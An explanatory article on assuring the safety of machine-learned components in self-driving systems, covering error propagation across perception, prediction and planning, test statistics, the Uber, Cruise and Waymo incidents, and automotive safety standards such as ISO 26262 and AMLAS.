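# Safety assurance of learned components in self-driving systems

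## How self-driving systems use learned components, and what assuring them means

A self-driving system is the hardware and software that does all of a vehicle's driving within stated conditions. US and UN documents call it an automated driving system, or ADS. The best-known examples are robotaxis, such as those Waymo runs in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Driver-assistance products, such as lane keeping, are not self-driving systems, because a person remains responsible for the driving.

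Much of the software in a self-driving system consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote. Assuring the system means producing good grounds for believing that it is acceptably safe. Car makers have long had methods for assuring conventional software, but these methods are poorly suited to learned components, partly because of how developers make them.

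### The stages of the system

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran across a street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation; Waymo reported that her injuries were minor. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. A similar scene, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, can show what each stage of a self-driving system does.

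The system first senses its surroundings. Cameras record images, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves. While the van hides the pedestrian, the sensors may register nothing of her. When a shoulder and a foot appear beyond the bumper, the cameras record a patch of pixels and the lidar records a few laser returns. The sensors pass on these raw measurements.

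Perception turns the measurements into a description of the surroundings. It detects objects, assigns each one a class and tracks it over time to get its speed and direction. The usual output is a list, and the new entry might describe a pedestrian twelve metres ahead and two metres to the right, moving left at walking pace, with confidence 0.8. Prediction forecasts how everything on the list will move, often as several possible paths with a probability for each, since the pedestrian may stop at the edge of the van or carry on into the lane. Planning uses the objects and the forecasts to choose the car's own path, a series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. Here the car might brake hard and stay in lane. Control converts that path into brake pressure and steering angle.

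In this arrangement the planner receives only the information about the pedestrian that perception and prediction pass on, and how soon it receives it depends on how fast they work. At 17 mph a car covers about 7.6 metres a second, so it travels about three quarters of a metre during a delay of a tenth of a second. "Milliseconds really matter," Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said of an object appearing from behind a parked car, in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

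Self-driving systems can use learned components at every stage after sensing. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) presents a typical design in which perception has eight computer vision components, and planning and control may use learned methods, traditional methods or both.

A modular system has separate stages that pass defined outputs to each other, so engineers can read outputs such as the object list and test each stage by itself. An end-to-end system learns as a whole to turn sensor data into a path or driving commands. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) cites an early example, a neural network that produced steering commands from raw sensor data with no separate lane detection or path planning. The term has since widened, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026)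 applies it to many systems that still produce objects or maps of occupied space as intermediate outputs, so long as training ties these to the final driving behaviour. Waymo's system combines features of both designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and also into embeddings, which are numerical codes that other parts of the network use. A second part, a model trained on images and text, reasons about complicated scenes. Both feed a decoder that produces forecasts and driving actions (Tsui, *ML at Waymo*, 2026). An engineer can inspect the objects in such a system, but the driving decision may also depend on the embeddings, which people cannot read.

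### Training by example and the missing specification

To build a pedestrian detector, people first annotate images by drawing a box around each object and giving it a class label. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters of a neural network, often many millions of numbers, so that the network's boxes and labels come closer to the annotators', on average, over the training set. Developers hold back some annotated images as a test set and score the network on those. The scores typically combine two kinds of error: pedestrians the detector missed and boxes it drew where there was nobody.

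A network can have faults that its test score does not reveal. Because training minimises average error, it tends to make the network more accurate on common cases and less accurate on rare ones. Annotators omit bounding boxes or misplace them. A network may also rely on incidental features, and the National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, they have the same gaps. For example, if nobody has collected pictures of people half hidden by vans, the network is not trained on such cases and the test does not reveal the omission.

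Engineers can specify what a conventional software component must do and check the program against that specification. A specification for the pedestrian detector would have to define what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and colleagues ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?", and point to evidence that rules only partly capture human categories of this kind, so examples are needed too. Developers can use some rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, to discard some false detections. But no list of such rules covers a person in a wheelchair, a person carrying a door, a child in a carnival costume and a person with only a shoulder visible behind a van, while excluding every statue and poster.

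The training examples therefore serve as the requirement, and they do this poorly. Unlike a written specification, which covers any number of cases its author never saw, a training set covers only its own examples. Its coverage of other inputs depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs. The National Academies note that smoothness is hard to achieve with some learning methods. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example in which a detection algorithm ignores a skateboard because the skateboard moves faster than the walking pedestrians in the training data.

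Developers can state a learned component's purpose and what its data must contain. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which sets out the safety argument for a pedestrian emergency braking system, includes detailed data requirements, such as a rule that every sample with pedestrians in it shows exactly one. But developers still lack a specification of the right output for an arbitrary image. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) estimated that, without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods recommended by the car industry's main software safety standard still apply, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them.

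### Conditions, tests and kinds of safety

Developers limit the problem by declaring an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, places, weather and speeds for which they design the system. The SMIRK data, for instance, exclude heavy snowfall because it is outside that system's ODD. The limit helps only if the car can detect when it is about to leave the ODD, and it may need learned perception to detect fog or failing light.

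Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use. It may arise because the training set had few examples from part of the ODD or because its images came from a simulator. It may also arise because some situations become more or less common. For example, if the car starts working near schools, children running between parked vehicles are no longer rare, and errors that had little effect on training because the cases were rare become frequent. New kinds of vehicles and objects also keep appearing, even inside the ODD.

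Self-driving systems are commonly tested in open loop or closed loop. In open-loop evaluation, the system runs on recorded data, and its choices do not change what happens next. Suppose the recording shows a human driver braking for the pedestrian by the van. A planner that brakes half a second later scores slightly worse for departing from the human's path, but the next frame still shows the scene from where the human stopped. In closed-loop evaluation, in simulation or on the road, braking late carries the car further forward, and the planner has to respond from there. Guan and colleagues stress that open-loop scores cannot measure how well a system recovers from its own mistakes, and a small deviation can take a learned planner into situations that are rare in its training data.

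The standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and divide the work by the cause of the risk. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns risk from malfunctioning hardware or software. ISO 21448 covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns risk from a function that is inadequate even when nothing is broken. A camera failing as the pedestrian steps out is a functional safety problem. If the camera and computer work, and the network runs as trained but mistakes the pedestrian's shoulder for part of the van, the problem falls under SOTIF. Many errors of learned components are of this second kind, and replacing a faulty part does not fix them.

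One common protection is a checker, a separate component that monitors another and can warn, veto its output or replace it. A checker does little to protect against a common-cause failure, in which both components fail for the same reason, such as a van blocking the view of both.

Developers present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim is about the whole vehicle in traffic. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), the report of a 2024 expert seminar, calls a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction in terms, because safety is a property of systems. Developers must still explain how a component's performance supports the claim that the car is safe.

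### How much a clean record proves

Without a complete specification, much of the weight falls on testing, so it matters how much a test can establish. Suppose that a system fails with the same unknown probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that it gets through all n without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

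(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a detector finds the pedestrian in all of 3,000 independent test scenes, its miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A single miss would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

Frames from the same scene are not independent trials. A camera may deliver thirty frames a second, but a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss her in the next, so 3,000 frames from a few scenes amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. The bound also holds only for the conditions that the trials sampled, so scenes from dry afternoons put no limit on the miss rate at night in the rain.

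The safety of whole cars is usually measured per mile and compared with that of human drivers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimated the US traffic death rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Less severe events require far fewer miles. The table applies the same calculation to the 2024 counts in NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), using the 3,294 billion miles Americans drove in 2024.

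| Event | US total, 2024 | Miles driven per event | Event-free miles needed to match the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 6,180,241 | 533,000 | 1.6 million |
| Injury crash | 1,676,700 | 2.0 million | 5.9 million |
| Fatal crash | 36,297 | 91 million | 272 million |
| Pedestrian death | 7,080 | 465 million | 1.4 billion |

These are rough targets. The table counts a collision between two cars once, so the rate per vehicle is higher. The averages also mix motorways with city streets and drunk drivers with sober ones. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives state death rates from 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The target would be about 640 million death-free miles at Rhode Island's rate and about 190 million at New Mexico's. A fair comparison therefore has to match the human rate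 to the system's ODD.

Tsui reports that by the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. That is ample for judging common crashes but fewer than the rule requires for deaths, even assuming there were none. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of miles needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares the 275 million death-free miles that the research institute RAND had calculated from older figures with 69 million under a Bayesian method, which combines the road record with a stated prior degree of confidence. But the reduction is only as sound as that prior confidence, which has to be justified by other means.

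Assurance is difficult partly because driverless miles, which test the whole car, accumulate slowly and only after someone has decided to remove the driver. Component tests are easy to run in large numbers before then, but they don't show how the whole car performs. What evidence would justify removing the driver, when the components have no complete specification and serious failures are rare?

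## How an error in one component becomes a crash

A pedestrian detector that runs at ten frames a second processes 36,000 frames an hour. Even a very good detector gets some of them wrong, but nearly all of these errors do no harm. Whether an error leads to a crash depends on how long it lasts and how the rest of the system responds. A test score doesn't measure these factors because it only counts errors.

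*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of forecasting methods, points out that an inaccurate detection or a lost track distorts the input to prediction, and that uncertainty accumulates from one component to the next.

### Persistent errors and lost time

Suppose a detector processes ten frames per second and misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. One miss delays detection by a tenth of a second, which seldom matters, but ten in a row delay it by a full second. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in ten given frames in a row is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. Now suppose the misses share one cause, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, and the detector misses the pedestrian in every frame of 5% of encounters and in no frame of the others. The probability of ten misses in a row is then 5%. The detector's per-frame score is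 the same in both cases, because it finds the pedestrian in 95% of frames.

Real detectors lie somewhere between these extremes. Let r be the probability that a miss follows a miss. The probability of ten in a row is then 0.05 × r^9. With r at 0.8 it comes to 0.7%, or about one encounter in 150. A developer who wants to know how often the detector loses a pedestrian for a whole second therefore needs r, and a test on single images taken from unrelated scenes cannot supply it. (The same arithmetic governs two redundant sensors that fail for a common cause.)

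The cost of a lost second depends on speed and distance. A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, and braking at 7 m/s² stops in v²/2a = 13.8 metres. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and the car brakes at once, it stops with about six metres to spare. If it loses t seconds first, it covers vt metres at full speed, and where the remaining distance is too short it hits the pedestrian at

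√(v² − 2a(d − vt))

where d is the initial distance. The table gives the result for several delays.

| Time lost | Frames missed in a row | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | stops 6.2 m short |
| 0.4 s | 4 | stops 0.7 m short |
| 0.5 s | 5 | hits at 11 km/h |
| 0.7 s | 7 | hits at 25 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 10 | hits at 37 km/h |
| 1.4 s | 14 | hits at 49 km/h |

The first four missed frames do no harm, but the fifth causes a collision, and each further miss makes the collision worse. If the pedestrian had been 40 metres away, the car could have lost almost two seconds to missed frames and still stopped in time. An error rate averaged over all distances counts potentially fatal misses together with the rest.

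Slow processing has the same effect as missed frames, even if every output is correct. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the car industry's standard hazard analysis to neural networks for perception, and identifies as one hazard a response too late for the car to brake or steer in time. Large networks need a lot of computing power, which is limited in a car. Developers can speed a network up by pruning it (removing some of its parameters), but this typically makes it less accurate or less robust. They may therefore have to choose between a network that misses more and a slower one, which a benchmark that measures only accuracy would favour.

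Delays also add up across stages. A detector might take 0.1 seconds, a tracker might wait 0.3 seconds before confirming a new object, and the brakes might take 0.2 seconds to respond. Each delay might seem reasonable in the specification for that part, but together they total 0.6 seconds, and the car in the example hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h even though no component has made a mistake.

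### Uncertainty dropped at an interface

A perception component often produces some measure of its uncertainty, but the next component often doesn't receive it. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that approaches a junction while an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. Perception detects the oncoming car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. If perception passes on a definite answer, prediction does not forecast a turn, and the planner drives on into the junction and a crash. If perception instead passes on the probability that the indicator is flashing, prediction can give some weight to a turn and the planner can slow down and avoid the crash, even though perception has made the same error.

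McAllister and colleagues conclude from this that reducing the errors of individual components is necessary for safety but not sufficient, because the accumulated error might be disastrous even if every component stays within its own tolerance. They want each component to accept probability distributions as input and produce them as output, and they observe that researchers had paid much less attention to the input. Their junction example is hypothetical, and they acknowledge a weakness in the proposal, which is that the usual approximations can understate a network's uncertainty and errors in these estimates may themselves accumulate.

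According to *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021), perception typically passes the forecasting stage only the most likely state of each object, such as its position and speed. This makes the forecasts overconfident, and the planner may treat space as free when another road user is about to occupy it.

The size of this effect depends on how a cautious planner uses a forecast. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that draws a keep-out region around each forecast position. The region starts as an ellipse that should contain the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability p. The planner enlarges it by the dimensions of the two vehicles and keeps its own car's centre outside. At each step, the car then avoids a collision with a probability of at least p,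 provided that the forecast's spread is right. For a circular forecast with p set at 95%, the region's radius before enlargement is 2.45 standard deviations. If the true standard deviation is one metre but the forecast gives half a metre, that region contains the other vehicle's centre only 53% of the time, so the planner's guarantee no longer holds even though the planner is working as designed.

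Shah and colleagues tested the value of passing uncertainty on by pairing this planner with two forecasting models that share the same core. Trajectron++ receives only the state of each object, while HAICU also receives the probabilities that perception assigns to each class. In closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a public planning benchmark, HAICU did better in complex scenarios. In one scene, the car with Trajectron++ swerved sharply in response to badly calibrated forecasts, but the car with HAICU stayed smoothly in its lane. The result supports McAllister's argument, though less directly than it could have, because the nuPlan data contain no class uncertainty. HAICU therefore could not make full use of its extra input, and some of its advantage may come from its training.

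*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) accounts for uncertainty about other drivers' intentions, their forecast paths and the car's own position. Leaving out any one of these made collision avoidance worse. But a planner that allows for every uncertainty may hardly move. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes judging an uncertainty by whether resolving it would change the plan. For example, the car may have to brake if the shape beside a distant parked vehicle is a person, but it would drive the same way whether the vehicle is a van or a lorry.

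### Masking, amplification and feedback

Later stages can completely mask an error. A tracker that keeps an object on its list through a few missed frames masks brief lapses of the detector, and a planner that leaves generous gaps masks small position errors. This improves safety but makes it harder to demonstrate, because the protection depends on how the components work together. For example, if engineers shorten how long the tracker keeps a lost object to get rid of phantom obstacles, misses that used to be harmless will reach the planner, even though the detector and its score have not changed.

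Later stages can also enlarge an error. If perception gets the heading of a moving car wrong by five degrees, its description of the present scene is barely affected, but prediction extends that heading into the future. At ten metres a second, the car travels 30 metres in three seconds, so the forecast ends up 2.6 metres to one side, most of a lane's width. The planner may then brake for a car that is staying in its lane or pull out beside one that is leaving its lane.

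A learned planner's own mistakes can also carry the car into unfamiliar situations, where the planner makes more of them. Suppose the planner makes a wrong choice with probability ε at each step while conditions are familiar and, pessimistically, gets every later step wrong after its first mistake. The probability that it has made a mistake by step t is about εt, so over T steps it makes about εT²/2 wrong choices on average. In a test that puts the car back on course after every step, the average would be only εT. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and ten choices a second, the planner would make about five wrong choices on average in a ten-second manoeuvre, compared with 0.1 in the test. Real planners often recover, so the true figure should lie between these two.

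Open-loop evaluation returns the car to its recorded position at every step. As Shah and colleagues point out, this hides how the effects of bad forecasts compound.

### A model of failures at intersections

Developers need to know whether errors in perception or in planning matter more. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, using a probabilistic model in which a car moves at random between eight states. In each state, the car is either at an intersection or between intersections, travelling above or below 15 metres a second, and either facing a hazard that requires braking or not. They used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often a car moves from one state to another, counting any deceleration of at least 2 m/s² as braking.

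An accident can happen only in a braking state. It counts as serious if the car is in a fast state and minor if in a slow one. When a hazard appears, perception either detects it immediately or overlooks it for a short time. The driving policy (here, planning plus any safety monitors) may then fail to respond properly. Popov and colleagues had no suitable data for some of these failures, so they tried a range of assumed values.

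In one set of runs, the policy was perfect as long as perception detected the hazard at once, but perception missed one hazard in 1,000. Over 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of non-stop driving, the probability of a serious accident was 0.1% and that of a minor one was 0.12%. In another set, perception was perfect and the policy failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵. The probability of a serious accident was then 1.2%, and that of a minor one was slightly over 2%. The paper describes the difference as two orders of magnitude, but these probabilities differ by a factor of 12 to 17.

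When both components could fail, the results fell into two tight groups. The policy's failure rate after timely detection determined which group a run belonged to, and changing the other parameters made almost no difference. In one run, for example, perception failed to detect one hazard in 10,000 in time, and the policy failed at a rate of 10⁻³ after a late detection but only 10⁻⁵ after a timely one. Nearly all hazards are detected in time, so they contribute about 10⁻⁵ to the risk. Hazards detected late contribute 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁷, a hundredth as much, because both components must fail on the same hazard to cause an accident that way.

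The policy's dominance depends heavily on the assumptions. Popov and colleagues themselves call a perception failure rate of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 probably very optimistic. By the same rough arithmetic, perception and policy would contribute equally if perception missed one hazard in 100. The detector in the earlier example, whose misses share one cause and affect 5% of encounters, would contribute about five times as much as the policy. These runs also assume that no accident happens before perception detects the hazard, whereas in the braking example the lost second directly causes the collision. The input for perception is a probability of failure per hazard, while the input for the policy is a rate over time, so 10⁻³ for one and 10⁻⁵ for the other cannot be compared directly.

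The model is more convincing as a design aid. The same probability of missing a hazard contributed most to serious accidents when the car was travelling fast between intersections, but at low speed it did more harm at intersections. A single required detection rate for the whole operational design domain would therefore be too strict in some places or too lax in others.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with a human operator behind the wheel to supervise. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

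| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's path |
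| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors thus detected the woman in good time, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time her classification changed, the system discarded her tracking history. It treated any object classed as "other" as stationary, and it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane once it had kept its label for a moment. The system never used the fact, plain from its data, that something had been moving steadily across the road for several seconds.

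About 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected that a collision was imminent, and a second design decision took effect. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had the system suppress braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system would check the hazard or the operator would take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began. Afterwards it would brake fully only if that could still prevent the collision. Full braking no longer could, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

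The earlier errors had left too little time to stop within the braking limits. At 2.6 seconds, judging from the recorded speeds, the car was just under 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit. With a correct forecast at that moment, the emergency rule would never have applied.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The car needed her to intervene because of how its software behaved.

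The fatal combination of an unstable label, a reset and a delay appeared only when the components ran together on a scene like this one. A classification test with people pushing bicycles might well have shown the changing labels, but it would have recorded them as wrong answers about a detected object, and its score would not have shown that a changed label erased the object's tracking history. A prediction test on clean recordings, in which every object keeps one correct label, would never have triggered the reset. The braking suppression worked as Uber had designed it. A reviewer could, however, have found the missing provision for people crossing mid-block by reading the prediction component's design. Uber afterwards changed the system to keep the tracking history when a label changes and to apply the maximum permitted braking even when braking can only reduce the impact.

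### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash at Cruise's request, and Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's findings, partly redacted, with a California regulator.

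The robotaxi tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Its forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the planner checked forecasts only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path. After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The system sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before contact, and because brakes take time to act, the robotaxi had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

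A collision detection system then used the object's tracked position just before contact to determine where the car had been hit. At that moment the lidar sensors supplying the track had only the woman's raised leg in view, out to one side, and the track did not match her real position. The system classified the impact as a side collision, so it tried to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on the map, so the system did not recognise the car's position as a proper place to stop. The car set off again less than a tenth of a second after coming to rest. It reached 7.7 mph and stopped only because the system treated diverging wheel-speed readings as a sign of a malfunction.

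The system had lost its classification of the woman as a pedestrian, but this error did no harm after the impact because Cruise had designed the collision response to treat everything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person. Cruise had no similar safeguard against the error in position.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed, so the crash falls under SOTIF rather than functional safety. It judged that a human driver would probably also have hit the woman, but that an attentive one would have checked what had happened before driving on. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a safety engineer's independent analysis of the same material, is harsher about the first impact. The robotaxi had more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and it showed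 no response when another vehicle struck her a few feet away. Exponent calculated that the last moment to brake and avoid contact was 0.78 seconds before impact, exactly when she landed, so a car that waited until then would have needed to react instantly. Koopman's case is stronger for the two seconds before that, when slowing down was an obvious precaution that, as Exponent accepts, some drivers would have taken.

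Koopman also says that the system in effect forgot a pedestrian it had just been tracking. This flaw was the more serious one in causing the dragging, because a record of her last known position would have been enough reason for the car not to move. When Cruise recalled the software in November 2023, it told NHTSA that the collision detection subsystem could make the car try to pull over when it should stay still.

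Tests of individual components would have had trouble finding this fault. Given accurate tracks, the collision detector would presumably have placed the impact at the front. Losing track of one tumbling person for a few tenths of a second would barely change a tracking benchmark score, and the pull-over manoeuvre was a sensible response to a side collision. A map check could have found the mislabelled edge, but that error would have mattered little if the system had classified the collision correctly. To expose the dragging, testers would have needed to run the whole system through the impact and its aftermath, with a person against the front bumper and low enough to be mostly out of the lidar's view.

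### Waymo and the towed truck

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was angled across a turning lane and the lane beside it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, neither car had a passenger, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which caused the system to mispredict the pickup's motion.

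Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the formal notice to the regulator, adds that the towed pickup's rearmost axle was steered at a significant angle, so the pickup did not follow the tow truck's path. A vehicle's orientation is normally a good guide to where it will go next, but this pickup pointed one way and travelled another throughout the tow. The notice covers 444 vehicles. Its field for the cause is blank, so outsiders cannot tell whether prediction lacked suitable training examples, received a poor description of the pickup from perception, or relied on a rule that did not fit towed vehicles.

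A component test could have caught this fault more easily than the faults in the Uber and Cruise crashes. An engineer could have tested the prediction component on a vehicle moving steadily in a direction other than the one it faced, and compared the forecast with the actual path. Someone would first have had to think of the case or find it in a recording. The test also would not have shown whether the planner would brake for a large object directly ahead as the gap closed, regardless of the object's forecast path. On the road, the planner twice failed to brake enough to prevent contact.

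The second collision illustrates how an error can repeat across a fleet. Two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same odd sight a few minutes apart, whereas two human drivers may well react differently. The error repeats for the same reason it does in successive frames, which is that its cause is still present. Until Waymo finished updating the software in January 2024, every car in the affected fleet had the same weakness.

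A more recent recall shows how hard it can be to assign a fault to one component. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards. A perception test would address the first explanation and a planning test the second. By contrast, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the school bus recall of the previous December, describes an error in the decision, since the cars had yielded to the bus and then moved off too early. For the construction zones, Waymo improved recognition, changed the planner's priorities, and made the cars slow down whenever the system detects that it may be in such a zone. Testing that last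 change means running recognition and planning together, because the car slows down only if an uncertain detection reaches the planner.

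## The case for assuring each learned component separately

Tests of single components would probably have missed the dangers behind the Uber and Cruise crashes. An engineer can still argue for component assurance from such cases, on the grounds that somebody should have worked out beforehand how well each component had to perform for the car to be safe, and then checked that it did.

Engineers derive safety requirements for the whole car from the harm it could do, divide them among its components, and show that each component meets its share. If the division is sound and every component meets its share, the car meets its requirements. Developers can gather this evidence before the car operates without a driver. When a test fails, they know which component to repair, and when they replace one component, they may be able to keep the evidence for the others.

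### How the standards divide the work

ISO 26262 sets out this procedure for electronics and conventional software. Engineers list the ways a function could malfunction and rate each resulting hazard on three scales: how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause it, and how easily the driver or someone else could prevent it. Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers set a safety goal for each hazard and break it down into requirements for subsystems, then for hardware and software, and finally for single units of code. Testing follows the same steps in reverse, from the units to the complete car.

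The ASIL affects hardware and software differently. Hardware fails at random, so the standard sets numerical targets for it, such as fewer than ten dangerous failures per billion hours at ASIL D. Software faults are human mistakes, so the standard gives no failure rate for software. Instead, it recommends methods for avoiding and finding mistakes, such as code reviews and tests that execute every branch of the program, and it recommends them more strongly at higher ASILs.

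Learned components do not fit this scheme, partly because they lack a specification. Processing a single image executes almost every line of a neural network's code, so a test that executes every branch shows almost nothing about what the network has learned. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 may contain no coding mistake for a reviewer to find. Like hardware, the detector needs a numerical share of the risk, but the software part of the standard provides no way to set one. An end-to-end system is even harder to fit into the scheme because it may have no parts with separate functions for engineers to assign requirements to. Salay and colleagues found conflicts in both the standard's hazard analysis and its software phases. Salay and Czarnecki later adapted each requirement in the software part to supervised learning and proposed new ones where they found gaps.

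Under ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, in which a function behaves dangerously although it works as designed. They test the system in known hazardous scenarios, then explore to find others and add them to the known set. If too much risk remains, they change the function and repeat the process. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, write the stopping condition as E[H] < ε, where E[H] is the expected harm per kilometre or hour and ε is the acceptable level.

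ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Of the standards that Pavlitska and colleagues compared, it gives the fullest guidance on the risks of machine learning. It recommends measures such as robustness testing, redundancy and data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples). But a developer still has to decide how many pedestrians a detector may miss. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* observes that such standards leave each organisation to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

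### AMLAS and the stop sign

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety argument for a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages with the example of a detector that finds stop signs in camera images.

In stage 1, engineers work out how well the detector must perform. They might start with the number of stop signs a careful and competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles, and divide it by the number of signs along those miles to get an acceptable probability of missing any given sign. The camera records each sign in many frames, so they use the frame rate and the rules of the car's decision component to convert this probability into a requirement per frame. In the example, the detector must find a stop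 sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Paterson and colleagues don't show the arithmetic behind these figures, which are safe only with a suitable decision component. The first requirement is scored per frame, so a detector could meet it and still miss one sign in twenty entirely. The second allows almost 18 false stop signs a minute at thirty frames a second.

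Stage 2 translates these requirements into measures that machine learning engineers use. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines how many signs it finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit. It must keep this score across set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Engineers must also show that a score of 0.90 guarantees all three of the original requirements, which is difficult because a detector can have a good combined score while doing poorly on one of them.

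In stage 3, engineers collect data and check that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the engineers remove the irrelevant signs. They have too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. They divide the data into a development set, an internal test set and a verification set, and keep the verification set away from the developers.

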